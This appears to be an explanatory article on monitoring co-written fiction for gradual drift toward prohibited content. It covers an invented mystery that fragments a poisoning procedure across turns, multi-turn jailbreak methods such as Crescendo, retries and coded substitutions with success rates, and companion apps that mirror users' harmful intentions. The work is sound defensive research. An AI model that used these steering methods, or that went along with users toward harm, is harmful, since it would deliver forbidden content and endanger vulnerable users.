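# Detecting gradual drift toward prohibited content in co-written fiction

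## What drift in a co-written story is and why checking each message misses it

Co-writing with a language model is a form of interactive fiction in which a person asks for a scene, a change or the next line of dialogue, and a chat model writes it. A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, and the *trajectory* of the conversation is its sequence of turns. *Drift* is a story's movement, over many turns, toward content the model's rules forbid, whether or not anyone intends it. Developers often guard a chat model with a *monitor*, a separate system that scores text for risk and can intervene. Many monitors score one message or one turn at a time, so they can miss a story that reaches forbidden content without any single turn looking forbidden.

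In this invented example, a user is writing a mystery with a chat model. The table gives the gist of each request and two invented scores, both from 0 (harmless) to 1. The turn score is based on that turn alone, and the conversation score is based on that turn and all the turns before it.

| Turn | The user asks for | Turn score | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opening of a mystery in a harbour town in winter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
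| 2 | Ines, a retired pharmacist whose landlord wants her out | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | A quarrel between the two on the stairs | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 4 | The night she decides that he will not live to see spring | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Her old workroom, with its rows of coloured jars | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 6 | A scene in which her nephew asks what the jars hold, and she tells him | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 7 | The same scene, but with Ines sounding like a real pharmacist | 0.18 | 0.45 |
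| 8 | The nephew fretting about accidents, and Ines explaining what would be dangerous | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 9 | The nephew begging her to give up the plan | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 10 | The page from her notebook, with no narration around it | 0.12 | 0.86 |

A mystery writer might make any one of these requests. The notebook page at turn 10 mentions only colours, measures and hours, and on its own it could pass for a dyer's notes. But combined with turns 6 and 8, it gives the reader a working procedure for poisoning someone.

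### What the model reads and what a check reads

The model that writes turn 10 of a story has turn 6 in its input. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with each request and the model writes the next reply from all of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also lets developers store the conversation on its servers, but it still bills the earlier text as input at every turn. Anthropic notes that developers can write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so the story so far may contain passages the model never produced. A very long story can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a single request can hold. The application then has to shorten the history, and a check that reads only the shortened version may miss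 the same early turns as the model.

A developer can check the user's message with an *input classifier* and the reply with an *output classifier*. Neither would find much at turn 10 of the example, where the user asks for a notebook page and the model lists colours. An *exchange classifier* checks the reply together with the preceding conversation, and can do so while the model is still writing.

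Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared these arrangements at Anthropic by having people try to break them. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against a pair of input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against an exchange classifier, which is roughly half the rate for about 50% more computation. There is little reason to expect the same ratio for stories, because two is a small count and the queries concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But their explanation does apply to stories. Coded words and substitutions, such as Ines's colours, can get past a classifier that reads only the reply, and they are easier to recognise beside the text that gave them their meaning.

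Other checks span multiple interactions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then examining the summaries together to find behaviour that breaks the rules only in aggregate. The company uses this process for cyber misuse and for models that operate computers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts from one conversation to later ones in cases of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Neither company presents these as tools for fiction, but they are needed there too, because a story can continue across conversations. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found one user reworking a single time-travel romance across more than 30 of them.

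### A formal definition

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure *conversational risk accumulation*. They write a conversation as a sequence of turns $S = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, where each turn $t_i$ pairs a user message with a reply. The conversation has a label $y(S)$, which is 1 if the whole of it violates the policy and 0 if it does not. A turn score $g(t_i)$ between 0 and 1 rates each turn from its own text alone. Risk has accumulated if three conditions hold:

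1. The conversation violates the policy: $y(S) = 1$.
2. Every turn scores below the turn threshold $\tau$: $\max_i g(t_i) < \tau$.
3. Some scoring function $G$ that also reads the earlier turns reaches the conversation threshold $\theta$: $\max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \dots i-1}) \geq \theta$.

The Ines story as a whole delivers a poisoning procedure, so $y(S) = 1$. Its highest turn score is 0.38, at turn 8, so a turn-by-turn filter with a threshold of $\tau = 0.50$ lets every turn through. The conversation score first passes its threshold of $\theta = 0.60$ at turn 8, two turns before the notebook page.

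Lowering the turn threshold to 0.35 would catch turn 8, but it would also stop permitted stories. Suppose a second story has the same first five turns, but the poisoning then happens offstage and a constable finds the landlord dead at breakfast. This story is a *benign twin*, a permitted conversation that matches the violating one in length and subject. Suppose the discovery of the body has a turn score of 0.42, since it describes a corpse, while the conversation score never rises above 0.34. Any turn threshold low enough to stop the first story would also stop the second, because the highest-scoring turn is in the permitted story.

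The third condition requires only that some suitable $G$ exist, so a function that returns 1 for every conversation would meet it. Meeting the condition is therefore little evidence that anyone can detect the problem in practice, unless $G$ also stays low on permitted conversations. $G$ does stay low on them in the example, but only because the example's scores are invented. Detection in practice depends on whether real scoring functions also stay low on real fiction that is permitted.

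Drift is also broader than accumulated risk. Suppose a war story grows bloodier for thirty turns and ends in extreme gore. The last reply would probably score high by itself, so the second condition fails and an ordinary output classifier could block the scene. A monitor that tracked the story across turns might still be useful, since it could act several turns earlier, when a small change of direction would have been enough.

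Mishra and colleagues also sort the failure into types. In *fragmentation*, the pieces of a prohibited whole arrive in separate turns. In *intent drift*, the goal of the conversation shifts in small steps from harmless to harmful. The Ines story mixes these two. In *behavioural conditioning*, which is common in role-play that starts with a refusal, the user keeps reframing the request, the model gives in a little each time, and the refusals fade.

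### Steering and unplanned drift

The definition of drift does not depend on intent. The user who asked for the notebook page may have wanted the procedure from the beginning, or may have wanted a convincing pharmacist and let the story develop from there. Drift that a user causes on purpose is *steering*. If the user's aim is to obtain prohibited output by spreading the request over several turns, researchers call it a *multi-turn jailbreak*.

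Both kinds occur among users of Character.AI, a service for role-play with invented characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of those users' Reddit posts, quotes people sharing ways around the service's filter. It also describes a smaller group who were surprised or upset when the chatbot moved an ordinary role-play toward sex. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. With the companion app Replika, much of the pressure came from the software. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) counted 177 reviewers, 22.1% of those it studied, who complained of persistent sexual behaviour they had not asked for. Some had answered "no" or "stop" without effect. Reviewers are not a fair sample of users, so the figure does not measure how often this happens, but the complaints show that a monitor which reads only the user's side would miss some of the drift.

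A story can escalate without either party planning it, most likely because of the model's own earlier text. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so a dark paragraph at turn 12 is an example of the expected tone at turn 13. The best evidence for this comes from experiments outside fiction. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) set a second copy of each model to press for harmful answers, and the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 15–44% by about the fiftieth. The simulated user's messages generally became milder while the replies kept getting worse, which suggests that the replies depended on the accumulated history and not only on the latest message. Salmani and Lewis caution against relying too heavily on this reading, because an automatic classifier may rate an indirect request as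 safe when it still pursues the harmful goal. Their simulated user was also hostile throughout, so the experiment is better evidence that history affects replies than that conversations escalate by accident.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied conversations with no hostile user. They had copies of the same model discuss controversial topics with each other for 20 turns, and found that each model settled into its own characteristic style whatever the topic. It had been observed earlier that copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk together tended to drift into mutual gratitude and mysticism. A possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping relay, is that each copy replies with a slightly intensified version of what it received, and the small increases compound. A person and a model who both keep raising the stakes of a thriller could plausibly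 do the same.

Something similar can happen when a human is involved. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of role-play companions and followed another 102 for two weeks. They concluded that the user's state of mind, the character's personality and the pattern of interaction together shape how interactions move toward risk. If they are right, looking for a single cause is often a mistake.

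A more ambitious hypothesis is that models escalate because stories do. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, argue from a review of other people's studies that models learn patterns of rising tension and conflict from their training text and slide toward them in long exchanges. Nobody has tested this directly. Rigby and colleagues concede that later training on human preferences reshapes a model so heavily that it is hard to trace its behavior to the original stories. One of the findings they review points the other way, since models play characters less faithfully the more villainous the characters are.

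Other work also suggests that unplanned drift doesn't always move toward darker content. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic grew less adversarial over many turns, and models told to be cold grew warmer, each moving back toward its default manner. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed from their original instructions and found that the distance tended to level off. So a long conversation is not in itself a warning sign. Much depends on the direction of the drift, which can differ between models.

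### Why fiction is the hard case

Steady movement toward violence is normal in a thriller, though it would be suspicious in a customer-service chat. Stories escalate by design, and people who write them with a model also work in small steps for innocent reasons, asking for one more revision or a slightly tenser scene. Gupta and colleagues found users who requested variations of the same story for months.

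A second difficulty is that characters say things their author does not believe. A monitor that treats a villain's speech as the user's own opinion will be wrong most of the time. A writer can also move from acceptable menace to a breach in a sentence or two. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to a role, shows how close the two can be in its written rules for a menacing game character. The character should threaten by implication and keep its ideology inside the fictional world. Explicit narration of torture is a clear breach, while "drifting toward explicit physical detail" where implication would suffice is a partial one.

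Dark themes are also often permitted, so their presence proves little. *BingoGuard* (2025), a moderation system that grades severity, distinguishes fictional violence that is neither extremely graphic nor approving from content that glorifies violence or describes its extreme forms. Chat models draw a similar distinction when they discuss books. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that they mention violence more often for unrestricted titles than for restricted ones, because classics such as *War and Peace* are full of it and the models treat it as instructive. Context can improve a judgement, but it can also mislead. In the same study, the models mentioned sexual content in 87.5% of their answers about restricted books, although only about 60–70% of those books contain any.

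In the collection that Gupta and colleagues studied, 34% of 573,453 English-language conversations involved fiction, and 35% of the fiction conversations contained at least one turn that an automatic filter had labelled toxic. A monitor that ended every conversation at its first flagged turn would have cut off more than 67,000 fiction conversations. Ending some of them was presumably warranted, but the rule is imprecise. The collection is not typical of all use, because 2% of the fiction users produced over 80% of the fiction conversations, and the service was free and needed no account.

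### Measuring the two errors

Fiction can lead a monitor to flag permitted text and to miss violations. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for moderating prompts and replies, found that the classifier's genuine false alarms came mainly from alarming words in harmless contexts. Its main weakness in catching violations was harmful requests inside elaborate fictional narratives. Two measures track these errors separately. *Recall* is the share of violating conversations that the monitor flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of permitted conversations that it flags.

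Suppose a monitor scores three violating stories at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.40, and three permitted ones at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20. With an alarm threshold of 0.60, it flags two of the three violating stories and none of the permitted ones, so recall is 67% and the false positive rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.38, it also flags the third violating story and one permitted story, which raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 33%.

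*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen violating conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, so it doesn't require fixing a threshold. The six stories make nine such pairs, and the violating story scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A monitor that guessed would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

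All of these numbers depend on what counts as a violating conversation. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) report a recall of 92.1% for their detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. They point out that some datasets mark a conversation as positive when the user merely attempts a jailbreak, while others do so only when the model produces the forbidden content. The choice matters for fiction because, under the first rule, a failed attempt to steer the story into forbidden content would count as a violation, but a story that drifted there by accident would not.

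## How often long conversations and role-play get past safeguards

Most available figures come from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model produce something its rules forbid. The usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which a judge, often another language model, decides that the attack worked. Researchers mostly run these tests on a model with no separate monitor. The rates therefore indicate how much a monitor would have to catch, not how often ordinary users see such content.

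### The 2024 human red-teaming study

Developers used to test their defences mainly with automated attacks that sent a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) instead had experienced red-teamers attack through conversation. They tested four defences built on Meta's Llama 3 8B model, using 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a public test set. Up to three red-teamers tried each task, with 30 minutes each. A human reviewer and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

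The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks against the CYGNET defence, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. Against the other three defences, their success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. The team published 537 successful conversations as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). The conversations average between five and six user messages each (2,912 in total), so a successful jailbreak was usually much shorter than a typical co-written story.

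About 92% of the successful attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn. That doesn't prove the extra turns were necessary, because nobody asked the same people to try with a single message. Li and colleagues suggest that experiment for future work and advise caution in comparing their success rates with those of automated attacks. Skilled people who can change tactics have advantages besides the length of the conversation.

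### Results for newer models

Human red-teaming is expensive, so later benchmarks automated it. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write jailbreak scripts of two to six user messages. They tried each script on several models, kept the ones that worked reliably, and used those to retrain the models that wrote them. The finished set has 10,389 scripts covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims.

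On a single try, the scripts succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini 75% of the time according to one judge and 80% according to another. Against four other small models, success rates ranged from 27% to 83%. These rates are high partly because the team discarded scripts that failed. They are useful for comparing models or stress-testing a monitor, but a typical attempt would succeed less often.

Song and colleagues also compared their scripts with single-message attacks that had the same harmful aims. The scripts did better, and their advantage grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points in one category at six turns. The comparison favours the scripts, though, because they had already been selected for success and the single messages came from a different generator.

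*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed models. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and, on average, about 466 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the models.

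| Model | Single-turn (%) | Multi-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 points between their single-turn and multi-turn rates. The multi-turn rate was higher in five of them and lower in the three Amazon models. The Amazon results don't help Cisco's sales pitch, which makes the report more credible, and they are evidence that multi-turn attacks are not always more effective. Still, a low single-turn rate is weak evidence that a model is safe in conversation. GPT-5.4 looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversation.

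The difference between the two columns does not isolate the effect of conversation. Both tests used the same models but different sets of requests, and one set may have been harder. The multi-turn rate is also the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of conversations. Each conversation had about 4.8 attacks, so the share with at least one success was probably higher. Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product adds, and developers have since released newer models. In the two Grok rows, which are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn rate, so a developer who changes one setting may need to measure again.

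### Gradual steering, more attempts or a lenient judge

Gradual steering is only one possible explanation for a high success rate over many turns. The attacker may have had more attempts, or the judge may have counted replies as successes when they were not really harmful.

*MultiBreak* shows how much repetition can do. Its scripts are fixed in advance, so a second try sends the same user messages again and only the model's randomly sampled replies differ. Against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one judge put the success rate at 26.6% on the first try and 77.9% within ten. If every script had the same 26.6% chance each time, ten tries would succeed with probability

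$$1 - (1 - 0.266)^{10} \approx 0.95.$$

The observed figure is lower, presumably because some scripts almost never work on that model. Even so, the 51-point gain came from retrying, without any improvement in the steering.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences for five published multi-turn attacks. The best known, Crescendo, moves a harmless conversation toward a harmful result in small steps that build on the model's replies. The study ran all five attacks on 159 HarmBench tasks, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 messages to the model, then with at most ten messages, no restarts and no more than three retries per turn. It also counted the results again under a stricter rule, which required three different judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives success rates against GPT-5, in per cent.

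| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Ten messages, own judge | Original settings, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |

Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81% to 11%, and both restrictions reduced it substantially. Foot-in-the-Door succeeded almost as often without the extra messages, but most of its successes no longer counted once the other judges' verdicts were included. Crescendo had the lowest success rate of the five attacks under the original settings and the second highest under the strict ones. On the study's other three models, it had the highest rate under the strict settings, at 46% to 67%.

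So a large part of the headline rates came from persistence and generous counting. The strict column may be too low, however, because requiring unanimity excludes real successes whenever one judge misses them. In *MultiBreak*, people checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies, and the judge built on a GPT model agreed with them only 13% of the time. It had marked as safe most of the replies that the people considered harmful. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, made the opposite mistake and marked 60% of the harmless replies as unsafe.

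Even on the strict count, the five attacks succeeded on 8% to 25% of tasks against GPT-5 and on 18% to 67% against the older GPT-4o, all within ten messages. To find out why the attacks still worked, Zhang and colleagues started from Crescendo and swapped its components for those of the other attacks. The component that writes the messages mattered most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Adapting to the model seems to help. The experiment had no single-message version of the attacks, so it can't show how much of their success depends on moving gradually.

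Two other studies measured safety turn by turn, and in both, most of the decline came early. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a test of medical conversations, about 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's first replies were already unsafe. An attacker who responded to the model live raised that to 78% at the second turn, and the rate hardly changed over the next two. A fixed script raised it to 51% at the second turn and 59% at the fourth. In the fifty-reply experiment by Salmani and Lewis, which covered only three open models and two harmful prompts, the share of safe replies had fallen to 38–61% by about the sixth reply.

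These explanations call for different things from a monitor:

- **Repeated attempts.** The evidence is in refused requests that come back reworded, sometimes in a new conversation. Many chat interfaces let a user edit an earlier message or regenerate a reply, which removes the failed attempt from the visible story. A monitor that reads only the surviving text would miss it. In fiction, retrying is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary revision looks much the same.
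- **Gradual steering.** Counting retries would not catch it, since the user may never need one. The monitor has to compare the latest turn with what came before. Given how early the rates rose in the medical test, it can't wait for a long history before it starts.
- **A lenient judge.** This is a problem for whoever tests or trains the monitor. With GPT-4o as the target, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was 86.8% by its own judge and 17.6% by all three. If the stricter count is right, about four in five of the conversations labelled as successful contained no real violation. A monitor that correctly let them pass would appear to have poor recall, and one trained on those labels would learn to flag harmless replies.

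### Role-play and character platforms

HarmBench tasks are mostly plain requests for harmful material, so these rates may not carry over to stories. In the Cisco tests, Conley and Chang compared five multi-turn attack strategies on the same group of models. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation of the Crescendo type had the lowest, at 20.0%. The differences between models were much larger, reaching 80 to 89 points within each strategy. A developer's choice of model probably matters more than whether the attacker uses role-play.

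The form of the writing may also affect how often safeguards fail. In *Voices Across Registers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests set in fan-fiction scenes got past the safeguards of eight models more often than established attack templates did.

Services built for role-play appear to begin with much weaker safeguards than general assistants. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) asked characters on 16 popular platforms 5,000 questions in 16 categories, including fraud, illegal activities and toxic content. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Rates ranged from 39% to 80% across the platforms and were below 25% for every general-purpose model.

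The study shows that a conversation on these platforms can be unsafe from the first reply. A monitor that looked only for a change from the story's opening would miss this. The study doesn't measure drift, because each question started a new chat. It also doesn't isolate the effect of playing a character, because many of these platforms run models that they have tuned for less restricted dialogue, and the tuning may explain part of the gap.

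Some of the unsafe answers were also good characterisation. Wei and colleagues write that a world of only "good" or inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and that users may expect foul language from a criminal character. They are more worried when the same character gives real advice on fraud. Characters whose occupation was villain, gang member or sex worker scored more than 15 points above their platform's average. Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, although the difference was statistically significant on only eight. A platform that tightens its rules for villains may therefore restrict the characters its users like best.

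A longer role-play doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona became safer over long dialogues, as they drifted out of character and returned to their ordinary behaviour. In dialogues centred on the persona, they also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. In co-written fiction, this would mean that a villain gradually becomes polite and the model starts objecting to the plot.

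### Tests with simulated users

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested two live services, Replika and Character.AI, with nine simulated users. Most of these users had a condition such as depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress. After some small talk, each one took the companion through risky scenarios of up to 15 turns. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, compared with 35.7% across 1,586 exchanges with Character.AI.

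The harm usually came from agreement. About 91% of Replika's replies supported or mirrored what the user had just said, and only 1.4% refused or set a boundary. When a simulated user announced a risky intention, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. Rates also varied widely by scenario:

| Scenario on Replika | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Compensating for eating | 62.5 |
| Risky sexual role-play | 48.6 |
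| Violent fantasy | 31.2 |
| Sharing financial details | 7.6 |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0.0 |

Harming a vulnerable user differs from writing a forbidden scene in a story. An AI companion that encourages someone to skip meals has failed even if every sentence would fit in a novel. The result matters for co-writing mainly because a good writing partner also agrees and builds on the last line. A model with that habit will tend to help a user who is pushing a story toward a violation.

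The overall rates are rough because GPT-5 labelled the replies, and it disagreed with human annotators on 13.2% of the 250 pairs they checked. That disagreement rate is nearly as high as Replika's overall rate of harmful replies. Juneja and Lomidze also chose scenarios that were likely to cause trouble, so the figures don't describe an average conversation on either service.

### Two weeks with real users

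Deng and colleagues studied something closer to ordinary use. For seven days, 102 adults with experience of role-play companions chatted with characters running on GPT-4.1, on a platform the researchers had modelled on Character.AI. The participants then stopped for seven days. OpenAI's moderation filter screened all 17,305 pairs of messages, and two of the researchers reviewed what it flagged.

The filter and the reviewers flagged 2,912 pairs, or 16.8%. Of these, 1,658 involved violence, 1,153 harassment and only 23 sexual content. The last figure is hard to generalise because the participants knew that a university was storing their chats, and people may want something quite different from intimate role-play in private. The characters generally went along with violence and harassment but turned down explicit sexual requests, often with an in-character joke.

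A flagged pair is not necessarily a violation. In one pair flagged for violence, a participant and a villain from a fantasy series gleefully narrate a sword fight. In another, flagged for self-harm, a participant asks Walter White, the drug dealer from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. Many services would allow both. Participants with low scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety had the highest share of flagged pairs, about 24%, compared with 6% to 11% in the three more distressed groups. A high share of flagged pairs was therefore a poor guide to which participants were vulnerable.

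The study also recorded when the flags appeared in each day's conversation. Depending on the group and day, the first flag came on average 13% to 46% of the way through, and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. In most cases, the gap between them was 30% to 60% of the conversation. Deng and colleagues conclude that risky content tends to emerge after a relationship has built up and then persist.

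Chance could produce a similar pattern. Participants exchanged about 24 pairs of messages a day, and about four of those pairs were flagged. If $k$ flags fall at random in a conversation, the first is expected at $1/(k+1)$ of its length and the last at $k/(k+1)$. With four flags, those points are 20% and 80%, each within its observed range. The distressed groups had more erratic timing, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of unstable risk. But two of those groups had only 10 and 12 members, and averages over so few people vary widely by chance.

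Whatever the cause of the timing, ending each conversation at its first flag would, on average, have stopped these users before the halfway point.

The conversations became milder over the week, with harassment falling from about 8.0% of pairs on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and violence from 11.6% to 8.8%. The novelty of provoking a character may have worn off, or participants may have settled into a routine for a paid study that asked for about ten minutes a day. Either way, the group did not show the kind of overall escalation that hostile simulated users produce. But the filter rated each pair separately, so a story like Ines's might not have counted.

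## Deciding what a story may not contain and which turn crosses the line

Before building a monitor, a developer needs a written rule about what a story may not contain. In the study by Deng and colleagues, for example, a filter flagged a fantasy sword fight, and without such a rule nobody can tell whether that was a false alarm. The rule also has to identify the turn at which a story breaks it, because a monitor that stops a story too early cuts off permitted fiction.

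### Published rules on fiction

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its usage policies set out what people may use them for. The newest Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is minimising harm. The hard limits seem to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found the "red-line principles", the company's commitments against the gravest harms, unchanged. The three tiers of content described below come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version, so a developer who wants exact wording for a labelling guide should take it from the current text.

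*Prohibited content* must never appear. This tier contains only sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real", and the rule still applies when a user supplies the text and asks for a revision. Writers can still address the subject. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a story in which a high-school freshman has sex with a teacher. The model refuses and offers a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, with no sexual detail.

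*Restricted content* includes information hazards, which are detailed, actionable steps for doing something illicit or harmful. A model may give a general overview of methamphetamine, but not a recipe with quantities, temperatures or durations. The only exception is for some transformations of text that the user supplied. The rule applies in any context, including when a fictional chemist recites the recipe. OpenAI also treats enciphered, reversed or translated content as equivalent to the original, so the rule covers Ines's notebook page, where the colours act as a cipher and turn 6 contains the key.

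*Sensitive content*, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable only in certain contexts, for example educational, medical or historical ones. In a co-written story, most of the context is in the earlier turns, which can show that a passage is acceptable as well as that it isn't. A check that leaves out the preceding twenty turns of a careful war novel may flag an amputation in a field hospital as gratuitous gore.

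Users and developers can override much else in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls these parts defaults and separates them from hard rules, which no user or developer can override. Users can override some defaults implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly asked for swearing. A story can therefore move a long way from the model's usual manner without breaking a rule, and a monitor that measured only that distance would flag permitted stories like this one.

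The hard rules should stay the same as the story develops. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to let lower-authority text, including their own earlier messages, influence how they interpret higher-level principles. A model that has written nineteen increasingly grim chapters should judge the twentieth by the same rule as the first. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so annotators should label test conversations by the written rule, regardless of whether the model complied or refused.

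OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban the sexualisation of anyone under 18, the promotion or facilitation of suicide and self-harm, and "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". The last phrase appears in a list about teenagers' use of the products, so it may mean role-play by a teenager, but it could also mean role-play about teenage characters. The difference matters mainly for violence, because other rules cover most of both readings for sexual content. The second reading would stop an adult from writing a novel about child soldiers. A developer has to choose one reading and write it down, or each annotator will choose their own.

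The same policies forbid users to circumvent OpenAI's safeguards, which is a rule about conduct. Someone who spends an hour trying and failing to steer a story toward a bomb recipe may have broken that rule even though the story contains nothing forbidden. It helps to label the story and the user's conduct separately.

The rules also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced extra principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. That guidance is directly relevant to romantic role-play. In *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, Chen (2026) reported in November that the new limits apply even when a question appears harmless. A sixteen-year-old writing a western might now get less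 help with a scene involving a revolver than an adult would. Annotators who don't know the user's age can't always label such a conversation correctly.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is harder to turn into a labelling guide. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Two annotators may well agree on whether a passage contains quantities and temperatures but disagree on what a model of good character would have written. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) also states that it does not fully fit some of the company's models for specialised uses. A fiction service built on Claude would probably need its own list of content rules with worked examples.

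Whichever rules a service adopts, each label should include the date of the rule it is based on. OpenAI updated the Model Spec at least three times in the year after October 2025, and a conversation that annotators labelled under an old version may need to be reviewed.

### Four cases that need different checks

**A passage that is prohibited in itself.** In a thriller about a drug gang, the user asks for the scene in which the cook trains his apprentice, and the reply contains a complete recipe. A good classifier could catch this violation from the reply alone, because the reply contains everything that makes it a violation. Elaborate fictional framing fools some classifiers, as the *GLiGuard* results showed, but the remedy is a classifier that handles fiction better. The conversation history adds only advance warning, since it may show where the scene is heading several turns before the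 recipe appears.

A passage can be prohibited because of a fact given much earlier in the story. At turn 4 of a family saga, the user gives a character's age as fifteen. At turn 60, the user asks for a sexual scene and refers to the character only by name. A check that reads only the latest reply can't catch this, because the reply doesn't contain the age. A monitor could catch it without detecting any gradual drift, by keeping a list of characters and their stated ages and consulting it whenever a passage turns sexual. The list would still include the character's age if the story outgrew the context window and the application dropped turn 4.

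Facts other than age can have the same effect. If the user mentioned at turn 2 that a character is a real colleague, a later scene that humiliates the character may be a draft of harassment, which OpenAI bans.

The relevant age is the character's age in the scene. A saga may jump forward ten years or flash back to when a thirty-year-old was fifteen. The user may also announce a new age just before the request, or edit an earlier turn that stated the age. A reasonable rule would accept a time jump that the rest of the story supports and reject a bare correction made immediately before a sexual scene. This will occasionally be unfair to a writer who made an honest mistake, but that writer loses only one scene, whereas wrongly accepting a correction produces sexual content involving a minor, the only kind of content OpenAI prohibits outright.

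The hardest examples are child-coded characters, who are written as children but have no stated age or a stated adult age. OpenAI's prohibition covers fictional minors but gives no test for recognising one when the story never states an age. If a monitor relies on the stated age, a user can evade it by typing "18". If it relies on youthful traits, it will flag shy adults, small adults and centuries-old elves who look young. It could instead consider the whole portrayal, including school years, guardians and how other characters treat the person, and let strong evidence of childhood outweigh a stated age. That evidence is usually spread over many turns, so the story's history is more useful here than any single fact.

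A careless rule would cause many false alarms on some services. The Reddit complaints in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* suggest that many Character.AI users want intimate role-play. If most of that role-play is between adults, even a small false positive rate would interrupt many permitted stories.

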